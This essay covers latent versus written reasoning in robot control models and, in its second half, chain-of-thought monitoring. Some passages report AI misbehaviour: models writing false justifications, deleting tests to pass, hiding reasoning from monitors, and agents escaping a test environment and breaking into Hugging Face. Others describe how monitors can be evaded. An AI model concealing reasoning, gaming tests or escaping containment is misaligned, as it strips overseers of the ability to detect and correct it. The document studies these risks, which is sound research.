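Both kinds of text worked far better than CLIPort on unfamiliar requests, although a language model has also learned from much more material. English couldn't express jobs that needed exact positions, such as placing blocks in a diagonal line. Programs succeeded at 62% of these jobs even when the instructions and details were new. A person can also read a program before the robot runs it, change a number and use it again.

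### Where a written command falls short

Some movements are hard to describe. Liang and colleagues note that no perception software of the time could detect whether a path was "bumpy". Shentu, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *From LLMs to Actions*, give the example of step-by-step instructions for dancing to a song. *Continuous Reasoning for Vision-Language-Action* argues that a written step such as "finish the first subtask" covers many successive movements, so it gives little guidance on what the arm should do in the next half second.

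Reasoning in text also slows robots down. *TacitVLA* (Lu, You and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier study which found that robots that reason in text before every movement can plan only 0.3 to 0.5 movements a second, compared with 3 to 4 for the same architecture without the text.

The least visible cost is in training. Let $\phi$ stand for the planner's parameters and $z$ for its message to the controller. If $z$ is a vector, training can trace an error in the movement back to the planner:

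$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial \phi} = \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial z}\,\frac{\partial z}{\partial \phi}.$$

If $z$ is a word, the second factor is no use, because a small change in $\phi$ usually leaves the word unchanged and a larger one abruptly replaces it with another. Suppose the controller often knocks over tall cups. A planner that sends a vector can gradually learn to send one that makes the controller approach tall cups more carefully, whether or not a phrase for it exists. If the planner sends "pick up the cup" instead, it gets no such gradual correction from the failure. Reinforcement learning can get around this, but only by trying different commands and observing the results.

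### A vector in place of the command

Latent Codes as Bridges, a system by Shentu and colleagues, keeps the planner and the controller but changes what passes between them. The planner is LLaVA, a language model with about 7 billion parameters that also takes images. The team added a token, ACT, to its vocabulary. If a person asks for something the robot can do, the planner writes a sentence such as "I will move the blue cube to the blue moon" and then emits ACT. The system takes the last hidden state at that token and uses a linear layer to convert it into a vector the controller can use, $z_{\text{ACT}}$. The controller receives this vector but not the sentence.

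Training minimizes three terms together:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lambda_1 \mathcal{L}_{\text{policy}} + \lambda_2 \mathcal{L}_{\text{LM}} + \lambda_3 \mathcal{L}_{\text{CLIP}}.$$

$\mathcal{L}_{\text{policy}}$ measures the error in the controller's movements when it acts on $z_{\text{ACT}}$, and it is the term whose signal reaches back into the planner. $\mathcal{L}_{\text{LM}}$ is the usual loss for predicting the next token, which preserves the planner's ability to converse and teaches it when to emit ACT. The remaining term compares the vector with a written description $g$ of the correct command, as encoded by CLIP, a separate model whose parameters stay fixed:

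$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CLIP}} = -\cos\big(\mathrm{sg}(\mathrm{clip}(g)),\, z_{\text{ACT}}\big).$$

The paper prints this term without the minus sign, but its stated purpose is to keep the two vectors aligned. The team found the term necessary. The vector replaced the written command while the robot was working, but it was still tied to written commands during training.

The team tested the system in two simulated environments. In one, Language Table, a robot pushes coloured blocks around a board. The new system succeeded on 80% of the standard tasks, compared with 77% for the original controller. The gains were clearer on tasks that require some reasoning, such as finding the block nearest a corner and pushing it to another of the same colour. On those tasks, the new system beat both an unmodified LLaVA and OpenAI's GPT-4V, which passed their plans to the same controller in words. But when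 the team fine-tuned LLaVA to write exactly the commands the controller expected, it did as well as a controller that received the correct command from the experimenters. The new system, which passes a vector instead of words, matched or slightly exceeded that result.

In CALVIN, the other environment, the robot must carry out five instructions in a row. GPT-4 has reworded the instructions so that they differ from those in the training data. The new system completed an average of 1.78 of the five, compared with 1.42 for the best earlier controller, and finished all five in 9.9% of attempts, versus 6.1%. But the earlier controller had only a small text encoder and no language model to interpret the unusual wording. The comparison shows the value of adding a language model, but not whether that model should send the controller a vector or a sentence.

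### Slow planners and fast controllers

Shentu and colleagues could run the planner much less often than the controller. On the long block-sorting tasks, the planner produced a new vector once every 40 steps, and the controller used the latest vector in between. Updating the vector more often brought no significant benefit. Many robots now use a similar design, in which a large model plans at a slow rate and a small model controls movement at a faster one.

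These robots differ in what the planner sends to the controller. Figure's Helix and its successor Helix 02 send a vector, while Shi and colleagues' table-clearing robot and the more recent $\tau_0$-VLA send a short command in English. We can't tell from their success rates which message is better, because the systems differ in so many other ways. Running the planner and controller at different speeds doesn't fully solve the problem of delay. Lu and colleagues point out that the controller either waits for the planner or acts on a plan made for an earlier camera image. Helix's planner updates its vector so often that the controller's instructions are rarely much more than a seventh of a second behind. With a planner that writes one command a second, they can be much further behind, which matters if someone moves the cup.

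### What the words contribute: the TacitVLA experiment

Lu and colleagues, most of them at Nvidia, asked whether the movement has to depend on the written reasoning at all. They distinguish three roles that the text can play in a robot:

- **Training target.** The model learns to predict the text, which changes the hidden states that the controller also uses.
- **Memory.** The robot keeps the text and reads it again later, for example to see how often it has pressed a button.
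- **Input to the action.** The module that produces the movement reads the text written for that movement, so it has to wait for it.

Their robot models have two connected parts. A "backbone", which is a vision-language model, reads the context $c_t$: the instruction, the camera images, the robot's position and any memory. It can also write reasoning $r_t$, such as the next subtask. An "action expert" reads the backbone's hidden states through attention and produces a short sequence of movements $a_t$. It does this by flow matching, which starts from random numbers and refines them into a movement over 10 or 32 steps. Training minimizes

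$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{flow}}(a_t) + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{text}}(r_t, \tilde a_t),$$

where $\tilde a_t$ is the same movement written as tokens, which the backbone learns to predict after the reasoning. The action expert never reads $\tilde a_t$.

The team trained three versions of this model for each benchmark. Explicit Reasoning gives the action expert both the context and the reasoning, from which it learns $\pi(a_t \mid c_t, r_t)$. TacitVLA trains on the same sequences with the same loss and settings, but a mask hides the reasoning from the action expert, which learns $\pi(a_t \mid c_t)$. No Reasoning has the same architecture but never trains on the reasoning text.

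Two of the four benchmarks need memory. RoboMME has 16 robot tasks, including four that involve counting, and RMBench has long tasks such as pressing buttons a given number of times. On RoboMME's counting tasks and on RMBench, the reasoning is the name of the next subtask, which the model adds to a written "ledger" that it reads at every later step. The other two benchmarks need no such record. LIBERO is a standard set of tabletop tasks, and its harder version, LIBERO-Plus, changes conditions such as the camera angle, the lighting and the wording of the instructions. PhysicalAI-AV tests driving. On these two, the model writes text that describes the scene and explains the next movement, then discards it.

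| Benchmark | No Reasoning | Explicit Reasoning | TacitVLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoboMME, trained on counting tasks only | 79.0 | 86.7 | 89.5 |
| RoboMME, all 16 tasks | 46.5 | 45.8 | 48.1 |
| RMBench, four tasks | 60.4 | 77.0 | 77.5 |
| LIBERO | 98.5 | 98.1 | 98.6 |
| LIBERO-Plus | 67.6 | 73.5 | 72.9 |
| PhysicalAI-AV, driving score | 46.4 | 52.3 | 52.5 |

All figures are success rates in percent, except the driving score, which is out of 100. TacitVLA did about as well as Explicit Reasoning on every benchmark except RoboMME, where it did better. Its action expert had no access to the reasoning text, so the benefit didn't depend on reading that text, at least on average.

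TacitVLA is also faster. In driving and on LIBERO, it simply doesn't write the text. On memory tasks it still has to, because later steps depend on the ledger, but it computes the movement first and writes the entry while the arm is already moving. The delay before each movement is then

$$T_{\text{action}} + \max(0,\ T_{\text{reason}} - T_{\text{exec}}),$$

where $T_{\text{action}}$ is the time to compute the movement, $T_{\text{reason}}$ the time to write the text and $T_{\text{exec}}$ the time the arm takes to carry out the current movement. On the counting tasks, writing takes 93 milliseconds and the movement 800, so the writing adds nothing. The next table gives average times in milliseconds on one Nvidia H100 processor.

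| Benchmark | Time until the next plan is due | No Reasoning | Explicit Reasoning | TacitVLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoboMME, counting tasks | 800 | 127 | 220 | 127 |
| RMBench, range over four tasks | 6,972–11,181 | 162–170 | 236–294 | 169–171 |
| LIBERO | 250 | 147 | 495 | 147 |
| PhysicalAI-AV | 100 | 127 | 269 | 127 |

On LIBERO, TacitVLA finishes within the time limit, but Explicit Reasoning takes almost twice the limit. The driving simulator requires a new plan every 100 milliseconds, and none of the three versions is that fast.

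On memory tasks, No Reasoning lacked both the ledger and the training on text, so comparisons with it there can't isolate the effect of either. The 17-point gain on RMBench comes almost entirely from one task, Press Button, in which the robot has to press each of two buttons a displayed number of times. No Reasoning succeeded in 7.7% of attempts, Explicit Reasoning in 73.3% and TacitVLA in 74.3%. On the other three tasks, the versions were within about a point of each other. The gain is therefore evidence for written memory, not for text as a training target.

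Words currently seem hard to replace in that role. Lu and colleagues list ten published results for Press Button. WLA-0, which also keeps a written ledger, scored 74%, and none of the others scored above 8%. MemoryVLA, which stores its memory as vectors, scored zero. The systems differ in other ways, but a vector may blur a running count that text records exactly.

LIBERO-Plus and driving give cleaner evidence that text is useful as a training target, because TacitVLA keeps no ledger and writes no text in either. It still beat No Reasoning by 5.3 points on LIBERO-Plus and 6.1 points on driving. Learning to predict the explanations must have given the backbone hidden states that are more useful for movement.

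The two reasoning versions also differed in ways the averages hide. With changed camera angles on LIBERO-Plus, Explicit Reasoning succeeded 51.5% of the time, TacitVLA 42.2% and No Reasoning 41.0%, so nearly all the benefit depended on reading the text. With degraded sensor input, TacitVLA did best at 60.0%, compared with 51.1% for Explicit Reasoning and 51.7% for No Reasoning. In driving, Explicit Reasoning covered 1.01 kilometres for each at-fault collision or departure from the road, while TacitVLA and No Reasoning both covered 0.87. These differences may be partly due to chance, since the team trained each version only once and the reported margins of error cover only repeated testing. Still, given these differences, it would be unsafe to conclude that reading the text never helps.

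There is also reason to expect that the result won't hold on harder jobs. Explicit Reasoning generates its text from context that TacitVLA's action expert can already read, so, as Lu and colleagues note, the text adds computation but no new information. Naming the next subtask in a tabletop task probably doesn't take more steps than the backbone's 18 or 28 layers allow. A job that requires a long written calculation might, and an action expert that skipped the text would then lack the result of that calculation. None of the four benchmarks contains such a job, and none involves a physical robot.

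### Thinking in vectors before moving

TacitVLA leaves out the reasoning before a movement, whereas other recent robots reason in vectors. *Latent Reasoning VLA* (Bai, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) describes LaRA-VLA, which learns to do this in three stages. In the first, it writes out its reasoning in words, predicts the hidden states of the next camera image, and produces movements as tokens. The second stage gradually replaces the written steps with vectors, much as in Coconut. In the third, a separate action module learns to turn the vectors into continuous movements. When the robot is working, it writes no reasoning and takes 135 milliseconds for each decision.

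Bai and colleagues also trained versions with different kinds of reasoning and tested them on SimplerEnv, a simulated benchmark.

| Reasoning | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 55.2% |
| Written text | 58.3% |
| Vectors learned from text | 64.6% |
| Vectors that predict the next image | 63.5% |
| Both kinds of vectors | 68.8% |

The ranking favours vectors, but each version made only 96 attempts, 24 on each of four tasks. The version using vectors learned from text succeeded 62 times and the version using written text 56 times, a difference that could easily be chance. The version without reasoning was also never trained on the written explanations. Given the TacitVLA result, this is an obvious gap, because some of the improvement could come from learning to predict the text rather than from thinking in vectors. The control versions of Coconut raised the same doubt about its success on logic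 puzzles.

*Fast-ThinkAct* (Huang, Man and colleagues, 2026) added a way to translate the vectors back into words. A "teacher" model reasons in text, using about 250 tokens. A "student" model learns to do the same job with six vectors, followed by five more positions that together mark out a path for the gripper. During training, a small language model called the verbalizer reads the six vectors and tries to reconstruct the reasoning.

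The teacher attempts each problem five times. The training procedure takes the reasoning from its best attempt, $\tau^+$, and from its worst, $\tau^-$, and minimizes the average of

$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{p_\psi(\tau^+ \mid z)}{p_{\text{ref}}(\tau^+)} - \log\frac{p_\psi(\tau^- \mid z)}{p_{\text{ref}}(\tau^-)}\right]\right).$$

Here $z$ stands for the six vectors, $p_\psi$ is the probability the verbalizer assigns to a text when given the vectors, and $p_{\text{ref}}$ is the probability without them. Each fraction measures how much the vectors raise the probability of that text. The function $\sigma$ maps the result to a value between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ is a constant set to 0.1. The loss falls when the vectors raise the probability of the good reasoning more than that of the bad. Two further terms train the student to match the teacher's hidden state at the answer and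 to predict the path.

The translation improves the student's performance. Without the verbalizer's loss, its average score on three sets of questions about robots and everyday tasks fell from 52.8 to 48.5. The complete student also beat its teacher, which scored 49.8. On RoboTwin 2.0, a simulated benchmark for robots with two arms, Fast-ThinkAct succeeded in 65.7% of the easier trials and 26.4% of the harder ones, compared with 62.4% and 24.7% for ThinkAct, an earlier robot model that reasons in text. Fast-ThinkAct took 0.805 seconds per decision, while the 7-billion-parameter ThinkAct took about 7.5 seconds. Part of that gap is due to size, but Fast-ThinkAct was still seven times as fast as a ThinkAct model of its own size, 3 billion parameters.

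After training, the robot no longer needs the verbalizer, but people can switch it on to see a description of the reasoning. For a video of an arm lifting a glass, the verbalizer described the arm aligning with the glass, gripping it and lifting it without slipping. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the verbalizer, like other language models, sometimes invents plausible but inaccurate details. They say this doesn't affect the robot's movements, because the action module works from the hidden states at the five path positions and never receives the description. But an inaccurate description could still mislead someone who wants to know what the robot is about to do.

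*Continuous Reasoning for Vision-Language-Action* uses a different test of whether vectors are meaningful. A second copy of the model must predict the right movement from the first copy's vectors. On LIBERO-PRO, a benchmark that changes objects, positions, wording and goals, this system averaged 64.0%, compared with 58.0% for $\pi_{0.5}$, a widely used VLA. Most of the gain came from moved objects (39.3% instead of 26.8%) and changed goals (37.1% instead of 24.8%). But the second copy's parameters are a running average of the first's, so the two are nearly identical. Their sharing of vectors doesn't show that an unrelated model could use them, let alone a person.

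### What written subtasks still offer

Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 1.5 got further on long tasks when it generated written thoughts than when the same model skipped them. This doesn't establish that robots need written steps while they work, because the model had learned to act with those thoughts as input and relied on them. Lu and colleagues raise this objection to a similar test of $\pi_{0.5}$. TacitVLA avoids the problem because its action expert never learns to depend on the text.

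Evidence that written reasoning helps robots generalize is easier to reconcile with TacitVLA. Lu and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which robots handled unfamiliar situations better after learning to describe the scene and plan in words. Their own results on LIBERO-Plus are consistent with that study and suggest that much of the benefit comes from the training.

In Shi and colleagues' robot, the controller never receives the person's request, so the planner's written command is its only source of information about what to do, whereas TacitVLA's action expert receives the instruction itself. The experiment therefore shows that an action module can do without the planner's notes if it has all the information the planner has, but not that a controller like Shi and colleagues' can do without the planner's command. A vector could still replace the written command, as it does in Helix.

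Correcting a robot doesn't require written commands either. A robot that passes vectors internally could still accept a spoken objection as input. But a person who can read the robot's next command has a better chance of objecting before the robot carries it out.

### Text that the action module never reads

TacitVLA can write out its reasoning for people to read even when the text isn't needed to control the robot. Lu and colleagues suggest generating the text while the movement is under way, which could make self-driving cars easier to interpret, but they leave this to future work. In their driving test, however, writing the text took about 140 milliseconds and a new plan was due every 100 milliseconds, so explaining every plan would delay the next one.

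Judging from the design, such text may describe the robot's plan, but nothing forces the movement to follow it. The text and the movement come from the same backbone and the same training examples, so they should often agree. However, the loss has separate terms for movement and text, and neither penalizes a mismatch between them. A car could output "slow down for the red light" while its action expert, which has no access to that sentence, plans to drive on.

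An action expert that can read the text doesn't necessarily use it. Explicit Reasoning's action expert could give the sentence little weight and rely on the camera images, which would be consistent with the small average difference between the two versions. Similarly, language models' written reasoning doesn't always reflect how they reached an answer. Researchers could test whether the sentence affects a robot's movement by changing the sentence and checking whether the movement changes.

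Even without such a failure, the ledger can differ from what happened, because each entry records what the robot was trying to do. A press that misses the button still gets an entry. On Press Button, both reasoning versions ended with a correct ledger in 99.7% of attempts, yet about a quarter of the attempts failed. In all of TacitVLA's failures on this task, the ledger had the right number of presses but the physical count was wrong.

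These differences also determine what a person can change by editing the text. In Shi and colleagues' robot, replacing "pick up the plate" with "pick up the napkin" changes the next movement. When TacitVLA performs a memory task, changing a ledger entry can affect only later movements. When it performs a driving task, changing the explanation has no effect on the car.

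## What overseers lose when reasoning is not written out

An explanation that has no effect on a car's steering can still help a supervisor if it usually matches what the car does. A language model's chain of thought can help in the same way, and developers already use other models to search these chains for signs of misconduct. Replacing the chain with vectors would remove that evidence. But GPT-6 Astra still writes out its reasoning in English and is harder to monitor than its predecessor, so the absence of written reasoning can't be the only thing that makes models harder to monitor.

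### How chain-of-thought monitoring works

The monitor is usually a second language model. It checks a record of the first model's work, including its chain of thought, commands to other software and final answer, for a particular kind of misconduct. Suppose a programming agent has to make a failing test pass. It can fix the program or delete the test. If it writes "I can't find the bug, so I'll remove the test", the monitor can raise an alarm before the agent changes the file. A monitor with access only to the actions would detect only a change to a test file, which programmers often make for good reasons.

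OpenAI's system has several layers, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. The first layer is probes, small classifiers that detect patterns in hidden states. Reviewer models then examine the reasoning and tool use, and investigating agents can read the full transcript and decide whether a person should step in. In September 2026, a model in training exploited a faulty network setting to reach the internet. The system flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. OpenAI also replayed its agents' July attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The new system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their test environment, more than 30 hours before they broke into Hugging Face. These times cover all the layers together, so they don't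 show how much the written reasoning contributed.

Other tests isolate the text. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) states that monitoring the chain can be far more effective than monitoring actions and outputs alone. The accompanying paper, *Monitoring Monitorability*, proposes three kinds of test. In one, researchers change the input, for example by adding a hint, and check whether a monitor can tell that the change affected the answer. In another, the monitor has to work out how the model reached its result. The remaining kind asks whether the result has some property that matters to the overseer. The paper scores a monitor by multiplying two rates:

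$$\text{g-mean}^2 = P(\text{flag} \mid \text{property present}) \times P(\text{no flag} \mid \text{property absent}).$$

The score multiplies the share of misconduct a monitor catches by the share of innocent cases it clears. A monitor with 90% on both scores 0.81, while one that flags everything scores zero because it clears no innocent cases. According to the paper, most frontier models in 2025 were fairly, but not perfectly, monitorable.

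Chains of thought are also useful after an incident. Infobae's *OpenAI admite que GPT-6 Astra reduce la capacidad humana para vigilar* (2026) reports that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who led an outside inquiry into the Hugging Face attack, wrote that a lack of transcripts would have greatly hindered the inquiry.

### Why a difficult plan should leave a trace

Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) make the main theoretical case for monitoring in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*. They observe that severe harms, such as a sophisticated cyberattack, require advanced planning. A long enough plan exceeds the serial depth of one forward pass, so in an ordinary transformer it has to pass through the text. If people can read the text, a monitor can find the plan there.

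The argument gives a minimum amount of writing. If a plan has $D$ dependent steps that the model can't regroup, and one pass provides at most $d$ of them, the model has to write down an intermediate result at least

$$n = \left\lceil \frac{D}{d} \right\rceil - 1$$

times. For the earlier example of 1,000 steps with 100 per pass, that is nine times. If the model could do all 1,000 steps in one pass, $n$ would be zero and the argument would offer no protection. The protection therefore shrinks whenever a new architecture adds depth, or better training lets a model use its existing depth more efficiently.

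Nine intermediate results would also give overseers very little to read. Monitoring works in practice because models write far more than they need to, and Korbak and colleagues treat this tendency as a separate reason for optimism. It is a weaker reason, because the tendency comes from training and further training can change it. They describe monitorability as potentially fragile and recommend that developers consider how their decisions affect it.

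### What the text leaves out

A model can use information without mentioning it. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) describes an experiment by Anthropic in which two models received hints about the answers to test questions. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. In a further experiment, the researchers rewarded the models for choosing wrong answers that followed the hints, and the models often wrote false justifications instead of mentioning the hints.

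These results don't refute Korbak and colleagues, who predict a written trace only for long calculations, because copying a hint takes a short one. But plenty of misconduct also takes only a short calculation, such as deleting a test or recommending one supplier over another.

The same limit applies to signs that a model has recognized a test. Exame also reports a November study in which OpenAI checked how often six models wrote that they might be in an evaluation. Depending on the model, they did so in 57% to 83.7% of attempts at one test, and in 4.6% to 23.5% of the real-use sessions OpenAI examined from Codex, its programming agent. A monitor can count these remarks, but it would miss cases in which a model changed its behaviour without making one.

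The text can also be out of step with the computation. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, tested nine open models on seven sets of reasoning problems. After each written step $t$, they estimated from the hidden states the probability $p_t$ that the model would give the correct answer, and counted the model as committed if $p_t$ was above 0.3. They then compared this with a label $c_t$, which is 1 once the answer has appeared in the text and 0 before that. Over $T$ steps, the agreement is

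$$\text{BCA} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathbf{1}\big[\,\mathbf{1}[p_t > 0.3] = c_t\,\big],$$

where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. The average was 61.9%. Agreement depended much more on the problems than on the model, and ranged from 91.6% for one model on MMLU-Pro, a set of questions that require a lot of knowledge, to 4.4% for another on ProsQA, the puzzles that Hao and colleagues wrote for Coconut.

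In 58% of the mismatches, the model's hidden states already contained a settled answer while the model kept writing what looked like deliberation. When Li and colleagues replaced the text at such steps with other text, accuracy fell by only 0.2 percentage points, well within chance. Much of the original text evidently played no part in reaching the answer. Agreement between the text and the hidden states also tended to be lower where written reasoning improved performance most, so a chain of thought can greatly help the model and still be a poor record of when it reached its answer.

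However, the measure covers only timing, and a probability of 0.3 is a low threshold for commitment (though the results barely changed for thresholds between 0.1 and 0.5). For many purposes the timing is unimportant. If an agent is going to delete a test, the monitor needs to detect that before the deletion, and it makes little difference whether the decision was fixed in the hidden states at line 2 or line 12.

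Training can make written reasoning less informative. If a reward depends on the content of the chain of thought, a model may learn to leave out incriminating thoughts while continuing to misbehave. OpenAI found that it had accidentally graded chains of thought while training some of its models, but concluded that this was unlikely to have had substantial effects. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* mostly accepts that conclusion, judging that OpenAI's evidence removed about 80% of the additional concern the incident would otherwise have caused.

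Pressure to write less can also push a model's reasoning away from ordinary language, since abbreviations and private shorthand use fewer tokens. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) describes test models that had become harder to monitor because their reasoning had been compressed or because a monitor had put direct pressure on them during training. Further training aimed at monitorability substantially restored it. The same method also helped monitors predict the behaviour of models that had not been degraded.

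### Text can be unfaithful and still useful

Researchers describe the quality of a chain of thought in terms of faithfulness and monitorability. Faithfulness is the degree to which the text reflects the computation that produced the answer. Monitorability depends only on what an overseer can predict from the text. A chain of thought written in a private code could be perfectly faithful but useless to anyone without the key.

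Written reasoning can be unfaithful and still help a monitor. For example, a model might receive a mathematics problem with the hint "I think the answer is 60", work out 45, and then answer 60. The working is unfaithful because it doesn't lead to the answer, but a monitor can tell from the mismatch that the answer probably came from the hint.

Faithfulness scores also depend on the measure used. According to Exame, Zaman and Srivastava showed in July 2026 that a hint can shape the written steps without being explicitly mentioned. For some models, more than half of the explanations that did not mention the hint counted as faithful on other measures. Anthropic's figure of 25% therefore understates how often the text reflects the hint, although a monitor may still find an indirect influence hard to spot.

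A plausible explanation can even make a monitor worse at catching violations. The UK AI Security Institute had GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November 2026, check records of how its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, behaved in a simulated security exercise. The monitor missed 19% of the violations when it received only the actions and 51% when it also received the full chain of thought, according to Exame.

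*Monitoring Monitorability* usually finds the opposite, and this result comes from a single comparison. OpenAI's system card doesn't give the number of records or explain the result. The two models also belong to the same family, so they may miss the same problems. OpenAI had temporarily asked the institute to use only OpenAI models to process full chains of thought, and the institute objected that this made its evaluations less effective. Still, both findings can be right, because an admission in the text makes a violation easier to detect, while a believable excuse can lead the monitor to dismiss an action it should have flagged. Running a second monitor on the actions alone would guard against such excuses but produce more false alarms.

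### Written and latent reasoning in the same test

Because written reasoning is such an uneven guide, it is unclear how much a monitor loses when a model reasons in vectors. *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (Ferreira, Aziz and Titov, 2026) compares four versions of a small language model, Llama 3.2 1B. One answers immediately, and one writes out its steps. The other two reason in vectors. One of these uses CODI, the method of Shen and colleagues, and the other uses SIM-CoT, which adds a decoder that learns to turn each vector back into the written step it stands for.

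The monitor had to detect whether the model relied on a hint. Each question came in two forms, with and without a sentence such as "I think the answer is 1020 but I'm curious to hear what you think". Let $a_1$ be the model's answer with the hint, $a_0$ its answer without it, and $h$ the answer in the hint. The label the monitor has to predict is

$$Y = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } a_1 = h \text{ and } a_0 \neq h, \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

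The monitor had access only to the run with the hint. The researchers always used the correct answer as the hint. A wrong hint would have made the monitor's task too easy, because a model that gives the same wrong answer almost certainly took it from the hint.

The original CODI and SIM-CoT models didn't exploit hints in mathematics. Their accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, fell from about 56% to about 30% when the question included the correct answer. Ferreira and colleagues therefore trained all four versions further until they used the hints, with little change in their performance on ordinary questions. The table gives the resulting models' accuracy in percent. ECQA is a set of common-sense questions.

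| Version | GSM8K, no hint | GSM8K, hint | ECQA, no hint | ECQA, hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers at once | 25.3 | 99.6 | 68.3 | 97.0 |
| Writes its steps | 59.5 | 98.6 | 63.2 | 95.5 |
| CODI | 54.4 | 94.5 | 65.8 | 96.3 |
| SIM-CoT | 54.5 | 93.4 | 63.4 | 98.8 |

The researchers measured the monitors' performance by AUROC, the probability that a monitor gives a higher score to a random case of hint use than to a random case without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect detection gives 1. In mathematics, monitors did clearly better with written steps than with the bare answers of the other versions, because the steps often didn't lead to the answer. Written reasoning helped less on the common-sense questions, where mismatches are less revealing because many different explanations can support the same answer.

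A probe that read the model's hidden states at the answer was the most consistent monitor across tasks and model versions, including the versions that reasoned in vectors. Monitors that read written steps could match it in mathematics. Turning the vectors into text and training a monitor on that text closed the gap in mathematics, but not on the common-sense questions. Ferreira and colleagues conclude that the task and the monitor's access to the model's internals mattered more than whether the model reasoned in words or vectors.

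That conclusion helps only overseers who can access the hidden states. The developer of a closed model can, but customers and outside researchers usually can't. The probe also had to learn from labelled cases of hint use, which the researchers could produce because they controlled the hints. A general-purpose language model can check a chain of thought given only a description of what to look for. Text may therefore be more valuable for catching misconduct that nobody has anticipated, but the experiment doesn't test this. Its mathematical chains were also only a few formulas long, much shorter than the extended plans that Korbak and colleagues had in mind.

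### More loops, with the text kept

Looped models add hidden computation between tokens but, unlike CODI, still write a chain of thought. In *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models*, Wang, Balappanawar and Zhang (2026) tested whether this hidden computation makes the chain less informative. They ran two Ouro models, with 1.4 and 2.6 billion parameters, at four (the default), six and eight loops. Eight loops give the larger model 384 layers of computation per token without adding parameters, so comparing loop counts isolates the effect of looping better than comparing different models would.

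The researchers chose eight tasks from MonitorBench, a collection of monitorability tests. Five add the correct answer to the question as the user's guess, and three add a condition that the model should take into account. A monitor then judges whether the chain of thought mentions this addition and uses it to reach the answer. Since the model would sometimes succeed without help, the score adjusts for that. If $p_1$ is the success rate with the addition and $p_0$ the rate without it, at least a share

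$$R = \frac{p_1 - p_0}{p_1}$$

of the successes must be due to the addition. The score is $\min(q/R,\ 1)$, where $q$ is the share of successes that the monitor flags. If the model succeeds 80% of the time with the guess and 40% without it, $R$ is 0.5. A monitor that flags 30% of the successes then scores 0.6.

Extra loops lowered monitorability on three of the eight tasks, and only when the model was instructed to keep the guess out of its reasoning. The table shows the smaller model's scores, in percent, under one such instruction.

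| Task | 4 loops | 8 loops |
|---|---|---|
| Logic | 77.9 | 41.8 |
| Science | 40.8 | 23.6 |
| Engineering | 54.4 | 43.6 |

The scores on the other five tasks stayed fairly stable. Weaker performance doesn't seem to explain the declines, since the change in success rate was almost unrelated to the change in monitorability across all tasks, both models and both kinds of concealment instruction (rank correlation −0.126). Chain length didn't fully explain the declines either. In some examples with more loops, the model treated the user's guess as a separate check on its own result, or left it out.

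Wang and colleagues also compared looped models with ordinary ones of similar size or depth and found no sign that looped models are systematically less monitorable. These comparisons are less reliable because the models also differ in training data and methods. The Ouro results are limited too, because the logic task began with only 50 questions and the team kept only those on which the guess helped at all three loop settings. Each question's score is also coarse, since it is based on four attempts. More loops can evidently make a model's text less informative in some conditions, but the experiments give no reason to expect this of every looped model.

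### Why GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor

The clearest reported decline in a frontier model's monitorability is Astra's. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) states that Astra is less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol, has more control over its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. Infobae reports that in one evaluation, telling Astra that its chain of thought was being observed shortened it.

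Control here means a model's ability to follow instructions about how to reason, such as answering a genetics question without using the word "chromosome" in its chain of thought. Overseers want models to be bad at this, because a model that can change its reasoning on request might also be able to hide something. Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’* reports that, in chains of 750 to 1,250 tokens, Astra followed such instructions 60.9% of the time, GPT-5.6 Sol 16.1% and GPT-5.5 1.7%.

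This was a rapid change. In March 2026, OpenAI had concluded that current models struggled to control their reasoning, and that their ability to do so was unlikely to pose a major risk to monitoring for the time being. The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* describes how GPT-5.2, told to avoid the word "XOR", noticed that it had used it and then did so four more times. GPT-5.4 succeeded in controlling its reasoning in 0.3% of cases with chains of 10,000 characters. That figure isn't directly comparable with Astra's, because control is harder in longer chains.

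*GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by thezvi, quotes OpenAI's account of the newer model, which reports that Astra sometimes succeeded when testers told it to avoid its monitors, and that GPT-6.2 Astra did better still in some tests. OpenAI has found no evidence that Astra hides a second meaning in ordinary-looking text, and infers that the risk may largely be limited to tasks that need little reasoning. The argument from serial depth would predict this, because Astra still has to write out its reasoning on harder tasks. That text remains informative. In the UK institute's simulated cybersecurity tests, it often showed that the model had recognized the limits of its assignment before exceeding them.

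OpenAI published a broader explanation in November, *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026). It examines how four factors affect two proxies for monitorability: how well a model performs without writing out its reasoning, and how well it can control the reasoning it writes.

| Influence | Reported effect |
|---|---|
| Pretraining that lowers perplexity | Better performance without written reasoning |
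| Some changes to the architecture | Better performance without written reasoning |
| Reinforcement learning | Can increase control over the chain |
| Training on text that models wrote | Can increase control over the chain |

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text after its first stage of training. For a text of $N$ tokens it is

$$\text{PPL} = \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log p(x_i \mid x_{<i})\Big).$$

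A model with a perplexity of 8 is, on average, as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among eight equally likely ones. Lower perplexity plausibly goes with stronger silent reasoning, because people often write down a result without the working, and to predict that result the model has to do the working inside a single pass.

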